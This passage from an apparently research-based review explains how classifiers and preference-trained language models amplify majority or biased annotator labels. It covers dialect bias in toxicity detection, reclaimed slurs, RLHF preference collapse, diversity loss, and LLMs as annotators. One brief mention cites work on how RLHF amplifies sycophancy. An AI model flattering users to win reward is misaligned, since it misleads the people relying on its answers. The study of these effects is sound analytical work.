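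We can tell whether a classifier amplifies the lean in its labels without knowing the right answers. A classifier that calls 80% of those comments toxic has amplified the annotators' lean, whether or not the annotators were too strict. The same mechanism applies to subjective tasks, because label variation from differing values affects training in the same way as variation from rushed work. Subjective tasks should therefore be especially prone to amplification, since even careful annotators label them inconsistently.

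The effect on people is less certain to carry over to content moderation. Participants working alone began with a slight lean towards "more sad" and lost it after the first block, so something in the pictures seems to have helped them correct it. A moderator judging insults has no such reference point and might drift further, or might drift less because they hold firmer views about insults than people hold about blended faces. If moderators did drift towards a classifier's verdicts and then labelled the next set of training data, their agreement with one another would probably rise, and a researcher could easily mistake that for better annotation.

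Another of the study's experiments is closer to a subjective task because its question, as the researchers acknowledge, has no definitive answer. They asked 100 people which of six faces, differing in race and gender, was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Participants then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men, and answered again. Seeing the pictures raised the share of choices that went to the White man from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

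### When classifiers widen gaps between groups

Researchers first studied amplification in pictures of men and women. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) examined a system that identifies the activity in a photograph and who is doing it. For each activity, they compared the share of men in the training labels with the share in the system's output on new photographs. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training data and 16% in the output.

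Cooking was a striking case, but across 212 activities the average amplification was 5 percentage points, and fewer than half showed any. The average rose to 7 points for activities in which one gender already made up at least 70% of the people. When an image doesn't show a cook clearly, a system gains accuracy by guessing the more common gender, a strategy similar to the toxicity classifier's.

Three years later, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, used the same collection and found that the system's probabilities were already exaggerated by 3.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points for its final answers. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, the final answers still exaggerated by 6.7 points, so most of the amplification came from having to pick one answer. They suspect that the rest came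 from overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and its probabilities move towards 0 and 1. A platform therefore cannot assume that a classifier's probabilities match its annotators' votes.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested the causes under controlled conditions. They sorted small images into two classes and inverted some to create two artificial groups. In one version, they inverted 80% of the images in one class and 20% in the other. Inverting an image didn't change what it showed, but a classifier could use the inversion as a clue to the image's class.

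Amplification depended heavily on whether the group or the class was easier to recognise. Inversion was easier to detect than the object, and classifiers relied on it heavily early in training. They quickly became accurate on images that fitted the pattern but remained inaccurate on the exceptions. Amplification then declined as they learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the classifier had to detect inversion and the objects defined the groups, early training reduced the bias instead.

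Amplification also varied with model size and the amount of training data. Very small and very large models amplified more than medium-sized ones, perhaps because small models could use only the easy clue, while large ones could use both to become more confident. Amplification was low with very little training data, apparently because the classifiers had not learned the pattern. It rose with more data, then fell once data was plentiful. Hall and colleagues caution that they tested only two-way image classification with two groups.

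Dialect seems likely to be easier for a classifier to recognise than offensiveness. Spelling, grammar and individual words can reveal a dialect, whereas judging whether a remark is offensive often requires knowing who said it to whom. Nobody has repeated Hall and colleagues' experiment with dialects, but their results suggest that a classifier would learn the dialect first.

### Dialect and offensive language

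The best-known evidence on dialect comes from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in one widely used collection of about 25,000 tweets, and with "abusive" at 0.35 in another of about 100,000.

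Classifiers trained on these labels wrongly flagged African American English tweets much more often than others. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white speakers. The second classifier's corresponding error rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

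The 46.3% error rate applies only to the African American English tweets that annotators had passed. The first classifier correctly labelled 94.3% of all the test tweets in this dialect, so it wrongly called at most 5.7% of them offensive. For those errors to make up 46.3% of the tweets annotators had passed, annotators can have passed no more than about 12% of the dialect's tweets. They had called nearly all the rest offensive, partly because the collection's creators found tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech. Most of the gap was therefore already in the labels, and the classifier can have raised the share of this dialect's tweets marked offensive by at most 5.7 points. But when a label is that common in one dialect, a classifier will usually assign it to ambiguous tweets in that dialect, so people whose harmless tweets resembled the flagged ones were more likely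 to have them marked offensive.

Sap and colleagues also applied the classifiers to tweets from outside the two collections. The first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 39% of being offensive, compared with 19% for tweets in white-associated English, so the gap was present before anyone applied a cut-off. When the researchers grouped tweets by the race their writers reported, the averages were closer, at 20% and 14%. The researchers assumed that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, and had no human labels for these tweets to check against.

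Researchers used 1,351 tweets to test whether telling annotators a tweet's dialect would change their labels. Without that information, annotators said that 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. The text was the same each time, so part of the association between dialect and "offensive" came from what annotators did not know or did not think about. The researchers acknowledge that some annotators may also have been anxious not to appear prejudiced.

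In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues later suggested that people who do not speak the dialect may find its ordinary features obscene. They recommended recruiting annotators who speak it or who understand that its features are not inherently toxic. Choosing annotators by race alone may achieve less, because Black and white participants in that study rated posts in the dialect similarly.

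More recent studies suggest that the problem has persisted, though they measure different things. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran a widely used public classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. At every cut-off between the extremes, the classifier flagged more of the African American English tweets. However, half of them scored below about 0.05, so a minority with high scores produced much of the difference. Ghimire treated every tweet as harmless and did not match the two sets for content, so some of the gap could reflect swearing or real insults. The model was also old, and its developers now recommend a successor.

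Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with affection or pride, are a harder test for newer systems. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation tools, including GPT-4o and Meta's LlamaGuard 3, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, assuming its author was also a member. Majorities judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses. Across the three slurs, the systems' agreement with these majorities ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every system scored below zero, which is worse than chance.

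These systems were not trained on those annotators' labels, so they were not amplifying the annotators' votes. LlamaGuard 3 and some other tools also classified whether a post was harmful, not whether the slur was derogatory, and Chance and Chang counted "harmful" as "derogatory". These differences would probably not matter to a community member whose post was removed.

One of their tests shows that changing the threshold can achieve little. Google's ShieldGemma outputs a probability that a post breaks a written policy. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language was allowed, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The tool's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But they attribute the gain to lower scores for both kinds of post, with no improvement in telling them apart. Like a higher threshold, the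 added statement would therefore let more of the real abuse through as well.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that a system that rarely flags anything in a language will wrongly flag few harmless posts in it, and can look fair by that measure while leaving its speakers exposed to abuse. Two of the three authors work for a vendor, Tuteliq, and their experiment compared eleven languages, not dialects of English. Their argument still applies to the dialect studies, most of which report only how often harmless posts are flagged.

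They also cite a 2021 test in which four classifiers correctly classified almost all harmless swearing but only about 18–40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. They attribute this to training data that contains many friendly uses of swearing but few of slurs. If so, adding examples from the communities concerned should help more than changing the cut-off.

The gap also appears in reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models were 4% less accurate on average for text in African American English.

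### Whether a classifier's uncertainty reveals the split

If a classifier's probabilities tracked disagreement, a platform could send the comments with middling scores to human moderators. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on film reviews labelled for sentiment, on Reddit comments from GoEmotions reduced to nine labels, and on posts labelled for hate speech. They measured the disagreement about each text by its entropy:

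H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the share of annotators who chose label k. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when the votes are evenly spread. They also calculated entropy from the classifier's probabilities and checked whether the two values rose and fell together.

The researchers compared an ordinary classifier with three methods meant to produce more realistic uncertainty, all trained only on majority labels. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several classifiers trained from different starting points. Monte Carlo dropout runs one classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off. Label smoothing trains the classifier to give every label at least a little probability. The researchers also trained a classifier on the annotators' full label distributions, to show what might be possible with better data.

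| Method | Emotion | Sentiment | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Label smoothing | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Trained on label distributions | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The figures are correlations between the classifier's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement, averaged over three language models. Ensembles had the highest correlations overall, although dropout's was slightly higher on hate speech. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in disagreement. In a second test, Alies and colleagues used the uncertainty scores to sort texts into ambiguous and unambiguous ones. Random sorting was wrong 51% of the time, the ordinary classifier 44% and the ensemble 41%. A moderation team that relied on the ensemble would send many undisputed comments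 for review and miss many disputed ones.

The classifiers did reflect disagreement at the level of whole categories. On the emotion data, five of the ten pairs of labels that the ordinary classifier confused most often, including "neutral" and "approval", were also among the ten pairs that annotators most often gave to the same comment. A platform could therefore learn which categories people tend to disagree about, but it could not identify the specific comments that divide them.

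One reason is that majority labels hide close votes, so the classifier's probability estimates how likely the gold label is to be "toxic", not how many people would choose that label. In the example with 101 annotators, a perfectly calibrated classifier would be 98% confident in a label that 40% of people would disagree with. A classifier may also be uncertain for reasons unrelated to disagreement, such as an unfamiliar word that every annotator understood.

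Small panels also hold the correlations down. The hate speech posts had about three annotators each, who either all agreed or split two to one. If the share of the population calling a post hateful were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, a model that knew each share exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the disagreement in panels of three. The 0.38 for classifiers trained on label distributions is fairly close to that limit, but the 0.07 for the ensemble is far below it. Panel size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the film reviews had five or six annotators each, which should make the measurements more reliable, and training on their label distributions still raised the correlation only to 0.29.

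## How training on preferences favours the majority answer

Chatbots and summarisers write text instead of choosing a label, but developers usually tune them on people's votes too. Annotators choose the better of two outputs, and training makes the preferred kind of output more likely. In theory, the model can end up giving the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even if the majority among annotators was modest and the reward model represents the split accurately.

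### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers call the standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Annotators see two outputs for the same request and choose one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each output y a score r(y), using the Bradley-Terry formula:

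P(an annotator prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1.39 predicts that 80% of annotators will choose y. If a share p of annotators prefers y, the gap that fits their choices best is

r(y) − r(y′) = log(p / (1 − p))

In the last step, the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. Without a restraint, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training therefore tries to maximise

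average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π stands for the trained model's probabilities and π_ref for the starting model's. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model but has the same theoretical optimum.

### How 80% becomes 99.9999%

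Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this optimum implies when annotators disagree. Suppose there are only two possible outputs. The starting model writes y with probability q₀ and the trained model writes it with probability q. Training then maximises

q r(y) + (1 − q) r(y′) − β[q log(q/q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

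Setting the slope with respect to q to zero gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + (r(y) − r(y′))/β

A small β therefore magnifies the reward gap. Replacing the gap with log(p/(1 − p)) gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues write this as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β), where π(y) is an output's probability after training, π_ref(y) is its probability before training, and p is the share of annotators who prefer it. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so p is raised to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows the results when the starting model is equally likely to write either output.

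| Annotators who prefer y | Probability of y, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 53% | 77% | 99.9994% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Preference training would affect summarisation models too. The researchers who built the TL;DR summary comparisons agreed with one another 73% of the time, which is what we would expect if 84% of them preferred one summary and 16% the other in every pair. By the formula, a model trained on that split at β = 0.1 would almost always choose the summary the majority preferred.

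Developers can produce a similar effect without changing β. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the same optimum and analyses best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In both cases, if a trait is over-represented among high-reward answers, stronger optimisation makes it more common.

### When the starting model outweighs the annotators

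Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, used the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. They traced it to the starting model. Even at β = 1, the trained model matches the annotators' split only if the starting model was equally likely to produce either output. If 70% of annotators prefer y but the starting model produces it 10% of the time, the trained model produces it 21% of the time and usually gives the output the minority prefers. If the starting model produces y 90% of the time, the trained model does so 95% of the time.

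At the smaller values of β that developers use, a clear majority outweighs most starting probabilities that favour the other output. With β = 0.1, the same 70% majority would get its preferred output 99.8% of the time even if that output's starting probability was 10%. A 53% majority would still get its preferred output less than half the time if the starting probability was below about 23%.

Xiao and colleagues measured how strongly real starting models favour one answer over another by generating random pairs of answers from two small ones, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The models often gave one answer in a pair nearly all of the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. Length may explain part of this, because each extra word makes an exact text less probable. The result is therefore better evidence about particular wordings than about opinions, since a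 model can express one opinion in thousands of ways, and each can be improbable even if the opinion is common.

### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgements behind two collections of chatbot answers whose creators had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher score as the preference.

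Annotators preferred different answers on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. At least two annotators strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public version of HelpSteer2 excluded pairs with high disagreement, so developers using that version could not train on them.

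The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
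| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements are about style. For example, on a question about whether to give a gold or silver necklace, some annotators preferred a 356-word answer and others preferred a 53-word one. Disputes about safety are common only in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts came from a collection designed to test whether models refuse harmful requests.

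### Reward models on contested pairs

A reward model that reflected disagreement would give two answers similar scores when annotators were split. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, then measured the average gap between its scores for the two answers in new pairs. The gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better answer, 1.22 when they diverged and 1.34 when they diverged strongly, which is still 85% of the gap for agreed pairs. Combined scores hide disagreement, but training on every annotator's judgement did not solve the problem either.

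A single score per answer cannot distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half of the annotators love an answer and half hate it, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is zero, the same as when nobody can tell the answers apart. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) similarly argues that training on the share of annotators who chose each answer shrinks the gap without recording uncertainty.

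Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a distributional reward model, which predicts a mean score and a variance for each answer, so the difference between two answers' scores also has a distribution. The researchers count a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. If the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call the answers tied. With the same average and a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 23% strong preferences for each answer. Another version predicts how many annotators will give an answer each score from 1 to 5.

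In the table, accuracy is how often a model gave the higher score to the answer an individual annotator preferred. Detection is the chance that the model ranked a strongly contested pair as more divisive than another pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 0.651 | 0.494 | – | – |
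| Nemotron (70 billion parameters) | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every annotator's label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Score prediction, combined scores | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

All the single-score models, including the two large ones, did slightly worse than guessing. The distributional models did better with little or no loss of accuracy, but 0.65 is still weak. A developer who used them to remove divisive pairs would miss many and discard many that were not divisive. Zhang and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these rewards, so they measured a gain in finding disagreement but did not test whether a chatbot trained this way would preserve it.

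*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows the predicted scores to form several clusters, and reports that they do so more often where annotators disagree more. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that comparisons alone cannot determine a mean and variance for each answer. One reason is that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged. The paper adds two reference points, called anchors, so that the means and variances can be determined. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the fixed boundaries for ties and slight preferences help to set the scale.

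### Whether trained models reach the optimum

The formula describes a perfectly fitted reward model and a language model that has finished training, and real systems may be far from both. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) is the closest test. They used everyday questions with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. They trained reward models on comparisons in which 100%, 75% or 55% of the labels favoured one side, then used those reward models to train copies of Meta's Llama-3.1.

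Much of the amplification came from the reward model. When 75% of the labels favoured one side, it gave that side the higher score on 83–100% of new questions, depending on the value. Each training question had only one label, and the researchers chose at random which questions got the minority label. The reward model therefore could not learn which questions were exceptions, just as a classifier cannot separate comments that look equally toxic.

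With a very weak penalty (β = 0.001, which the paper reports as its inverse, 1,000), the language model gave the majority's answer the higher probability on 93% of new questions when 75% of the training labels were on one side. It did so on 92% of questions when the labels were unanimous, and on 70% when 55% of them were on one side. These are shares of questions, not the shares of outputs that the formula predicts.

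At β = 0.1, however, even unanimous labels hardly moved the model, which favoured the trained side on 57% of questions. Small reward gaps explain much of this. A perfectly fitted reward model would have a gap of 1.10 for a 75% majority, but the median gaps were between 0.03 and 0.26. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.10 multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by 2.7, whereas the perfectly fitted gap would multiply them by about 59,000. The reward models were trained for only one pass through a few hundred comparisons, so commercial ones may fit the votes more closely. The results at this setting are also less reliable because the trained model gave only 13% of its probability to the two answer letters.

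Preference training is not the only cause of narrow output. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much a model's answers to the same request differed in meaning after each stage of training. They studied two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summarisation.

| Change in diversity, as a share of the original model's | Reasoning version | Instruction version |
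|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Preference training (DPO) | −4% | −23% |
| Final reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |

Both versions lost more diversity from imitating examples than from preference training. The reasoning version had learned from the answers of only two other models, which left little variety for DPO to remove. In the instruction version, DPO removed the most diversity from summarisation and from reasoning about code. The final stage rewarded answers that passed software checks and had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the p^(1/β) formula does not describe it.

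Some of the lost variety came from poor answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the reduction remained on a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. A language model acting as judge also rated the fully trained models' news summaries as much better. The diversity scores do not measure whose opinions disappeared.

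The evidence on the largest commercial models is less direct. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. In 80.5% of the 750 replies, the model compared time to a river. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, and nobody had measured how often people would choose a river. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. The experiment does not separate the effect of preference training from that of the text the models first learned from.

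### Separating variety from caution

Slocum and colleagues' remedy starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It keeps outputs plausible to the starting model, and it keeps them varied. A small β weakens both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight:

average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's outputs, which is higher when they are more varied. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is higher when the starting model would find them less likely. The optimum becomes

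π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

With α = 1 and a neutral starting model, an answer that 80% of people prefer makes up 80% of the outputs. If β is 0.1, setting α to 1 also reduces a 99-to-1 bias towards one answer in the starting model to about 61 to 39.

The experiments mostly used values of α well below that setting, because answers got worse as α rose. In a test on 60 political statements, Soft Preference Learning with α = 0.2 produced more varied opinions than ordinary DPO. It also kept the text coherent, while making word choice more random often made the text incoherent. But at α = 0.2, the formula would still turn an 80% majority into 99.9% of the outputs, and the test did not compare the spread of the model's opinions with the spread among people.

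The clearest gains were in mathematics, where a wider range of attempts can help. The share of hard problems solved in a school-level collection rose from 48.75% to 58.34% with 128 attempts at each problem, but the share of easy problems solved with a single attempt fell from 34.18% to 24.33%.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy term and proved that the optimal language model would match the reward model's preferences. In practice, this made OPT-1.3B write nonsense. They then applied the entropy term only to outputs that were reasonably likely under the starting model. Their measure of the mismatch between the language model's and reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Matching a reward model helps minorities only if the reward model's preferences reflect their votes, and the preferences of a reward model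 trained on majority labels may not.

Dierking and colleagues would instead let developers specify the mix of views they want. During training, another language model rates the stance of each answer, and a penalty grows as the overall mix moves away from the target. In two preliminary tests, the penalty moved the model's answers on one value closer to the target while training pushed the model towards one side of a different value. Developers would still have to decide which mix is right.

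### When favouring the majority is right

These remedies would be a mistake if the minority's votes were errors. If everyone would prefer answer A on reflection, a model that always gives it serves everyone. A single round of votes cannot distinguish such errors from real differences in taste. Slocum and colleagues accept that giving the majority extra weight can remove noise. They cite a 37% disagreement rate in HH-RLHF, a dataset they used in several experiments, and research attributing much of that disagreement to random error.

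Annotator error could also explain some of the disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' figures. If four annotators each chose the wrong answer 10% of the time and never called a tie, 34% of pairs would show a disagreement. The researchers found plausible reasons for most of the disagreements they read, and agreed moderately well on what those reasons were (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). However, two answers often differ in length, so a careless choice between them can look like a difference in taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic possibility that some annotators have no underlying preference and answer only because someone asked.

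Even when the disagreement is real, copying its proportions may not serve users well. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model that is always direct satisfies 60% of people. A model that is direct 60% of the time, at random, satisfies only 52%, just as a classifier loses accuracy by copying the proportions in its labels. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the same 60–40 split to argue that models should learn what each user prefers. It points out that someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets an answer that doesn't suit them in any of the three. On a disputed political question, a single answer can also describe several positions, a case the two-output formula does not cover.

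A one-sided default does less harm if users can override it, for instance by asking for a shorter answer. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training can make the default harder to override. They used DPO with unanimous labels to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, then told it which side to take. With a strong penalty for departing from the original model (β = 2), it could follow instructions to take either side on over 80% of questions. With a weak penalty (β = 0.05), it could do so on fewer than 25%.

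After learning to imitate one side's answers, Llama-3.1 models could take either side on request on only 0.9% of multiple-choice questions, down from 88%. The loss was smaller when models answered in their own words. Further training to recognise which answer matched a given view raised the multiple-choice figure to 95%, though the models still chose the side they had first learned to imitate on 90% of questions when not told which to take.

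## Language models as annotators and judges

A developer can ask a general-purpose language model for labels instead of training a classifier on annotators' votes. The model receives the text and a codebook, like an annotator, but any bias in its answers comes from its general training rather than from a particular panel of annotators. To replace a panel, the model would need to give the label most annotators would choose and vary its answers where theirs vary.

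### Sampling answers or asking for proportions

Researchers have two main ways to get a label distribution from a language model. The first is repeated sampling, in which they ask for a label many times and count the replies. They usually set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, above zero so that the replies can differ. If 7 of 10 replies are "offensive", the sampled distribution is 70% offensive. Some models also provide the probability of each answer, which makes repeated sampling unnecessary. The second way is to ask the model once what share of annotators would choose each label, which gives a stated distribution.

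The distribution of human labels that a model states can differ widely from the distribution of labels it gives when sampled repeatedly. A model may estimate that 60% of people would find a comment offensive and still answer "offensive" every time it is asked for a label. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". On opinion surveys, according to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), stated distributions are closer to the shape of human opinion, while the model's own answer probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options. Stated distributions may therefore help a platform find comments that divide people, but sampled labels show which verdicts its users would get.

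Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared both kinds with annotators' votes on hate speech, emotion and chatbot answers. Let p_d be the share of annotators who gave text d a certain label, and p̂_d the model's share. The researchers used two measures:

distance = average of |p_d − p̂_d| over all texts

variance correlation = correlation between p_d(1 − p_d) and p̂_d(1 − p̂_d)

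The distance measures how far the model's proportions are from people's, and the correlation measures whether the model's replies vary most on the texts people disagree about most. Both are necessary, since if 20% of people call a text hateful and 80% of a model's replies do, the variances are equal but the majority labels are opposite.

Across 120 matched comparisons, stated proportions were closer than sampled distributions to the human distribution 92.5% of the time and had the higher variance correlation 95% of the time, but they predicted the majority label better only 28% of the time. The question's wording partly explains this. To get the sampled distributions, Ni and colleagues asked models for the most likely human label. If 60% of people would call a text hateful, the correct answer is always "hateful", so the sampled distribution would be 40 percentage points away from the human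 one.

### How closely models match people on emotion

Inoshita and colleagues sampled answers without asking for the majority's view. They asked four models which emotions each of 2,000 GoEmotions comments expressed, collecting 40 replies per comment from each model at four temperatures. They then measured how far each model's distribution q was from the annotators' distribution p with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

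JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m is the average of p and q

The measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no labels. The researchers also checked whether a model's entropy rose and fell with the annotators'. For comparison, they included RoBERTa, a much smaller model that another developer had trained on GoEmotions.

| Model | Divergence from annotators | Correlation of entropies | Use of "neutral" compared with annotators |
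|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.30 | 0.47 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 | +16 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.56 | 0.23 | −12 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 | −14 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 | −4 points |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced GPT-5.4 mini's divergence only from 0.575 to 0.554, so too little randomness does not explain the gap. Even on comments where all the annotators had agreed, the prompted models diverged by 0.31–0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa, so they often chose different emotions from people. Three of the four models overused "disapproval" by 16–27 points.

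Different instructions may explain some of this. GoEmotions annotators chose "neutral" whenever they were not confident of any emotion, but the prompt told models to choose it only if the text expressed no specific emotion. RoBERTa could learn the annotators' habit from their labels. RoBERTa may also have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers say they drew the 2,000 comments from the full collection, and RoBERTa had trained on most of it.

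The models came closest to people on emotions that a single word signals. For each emotion, the researchers measured the correlation across comments between how often a model chose it and how often the annotators did. The correlations were 0.63–0.76 for gratitude and 0.06–0.18 for realization. People also agree poorly with each other on realization, so no model could match their votes very closely.

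Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence of the prompted models partly because its predictions were cautious. On EmoBank, which uses numerical ratings, it also had the smallest average error, but its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale and tracked human ratings less closely than GPT-5.4 mini's did. A model can therefore have a low average error even when its ratings vary less than people's do.

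Missing context, too, is only part of the problem. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) gave models all the preceding turns of a dialogue. Four people relabelled 200 utterances from each of four datasets, including IEMOCAP and two based on the television series *Friends*. With the original label counted as a fifth vote, at least four of the five agreed in only 35% of cases. Average kappa ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 across the datasets.

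Eight models agreed with one another on 59–69% of the utterances, depending on the dataset, and 76–86% of the labels they agreed on were neutral or positive. Neutral utterances are common in the data and people also agreed mostly on those, so without the equivalent percentage for people, it is unclear whether the models favoured neutral and positive labels more than people did. Errors on rare emotions are better evidence of a shared bias. Four models tested against the original labels of one *Friends* dataset often labelled disgust as anger or neutral.

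The eight models scored 70–97% under a more generous rule that accepted any label at least one person had chosen. Most of their answers were therefore defensible. But a model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100%, so a high score does not show that a model can recognise minority readings.

Ben Khalifa and colleagues also used LLMs to judge whether a proposed emotion was plausible in context. The judges agreed with people at kappas of 0.32 to 0.67, depending on the model and dataset. This is more promising than the results for general-purpose models judging summaries of public opinions. The researchers report low false-positive rates of 14–32%, but these equal the overall error rate in every case, so they may not measure how often the judges accepted an emotion nobody had chosen.

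### Training on answers that software can check

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them largely on mathematics and programming problems with answers that software can check, which subjective tasks lack. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, at sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

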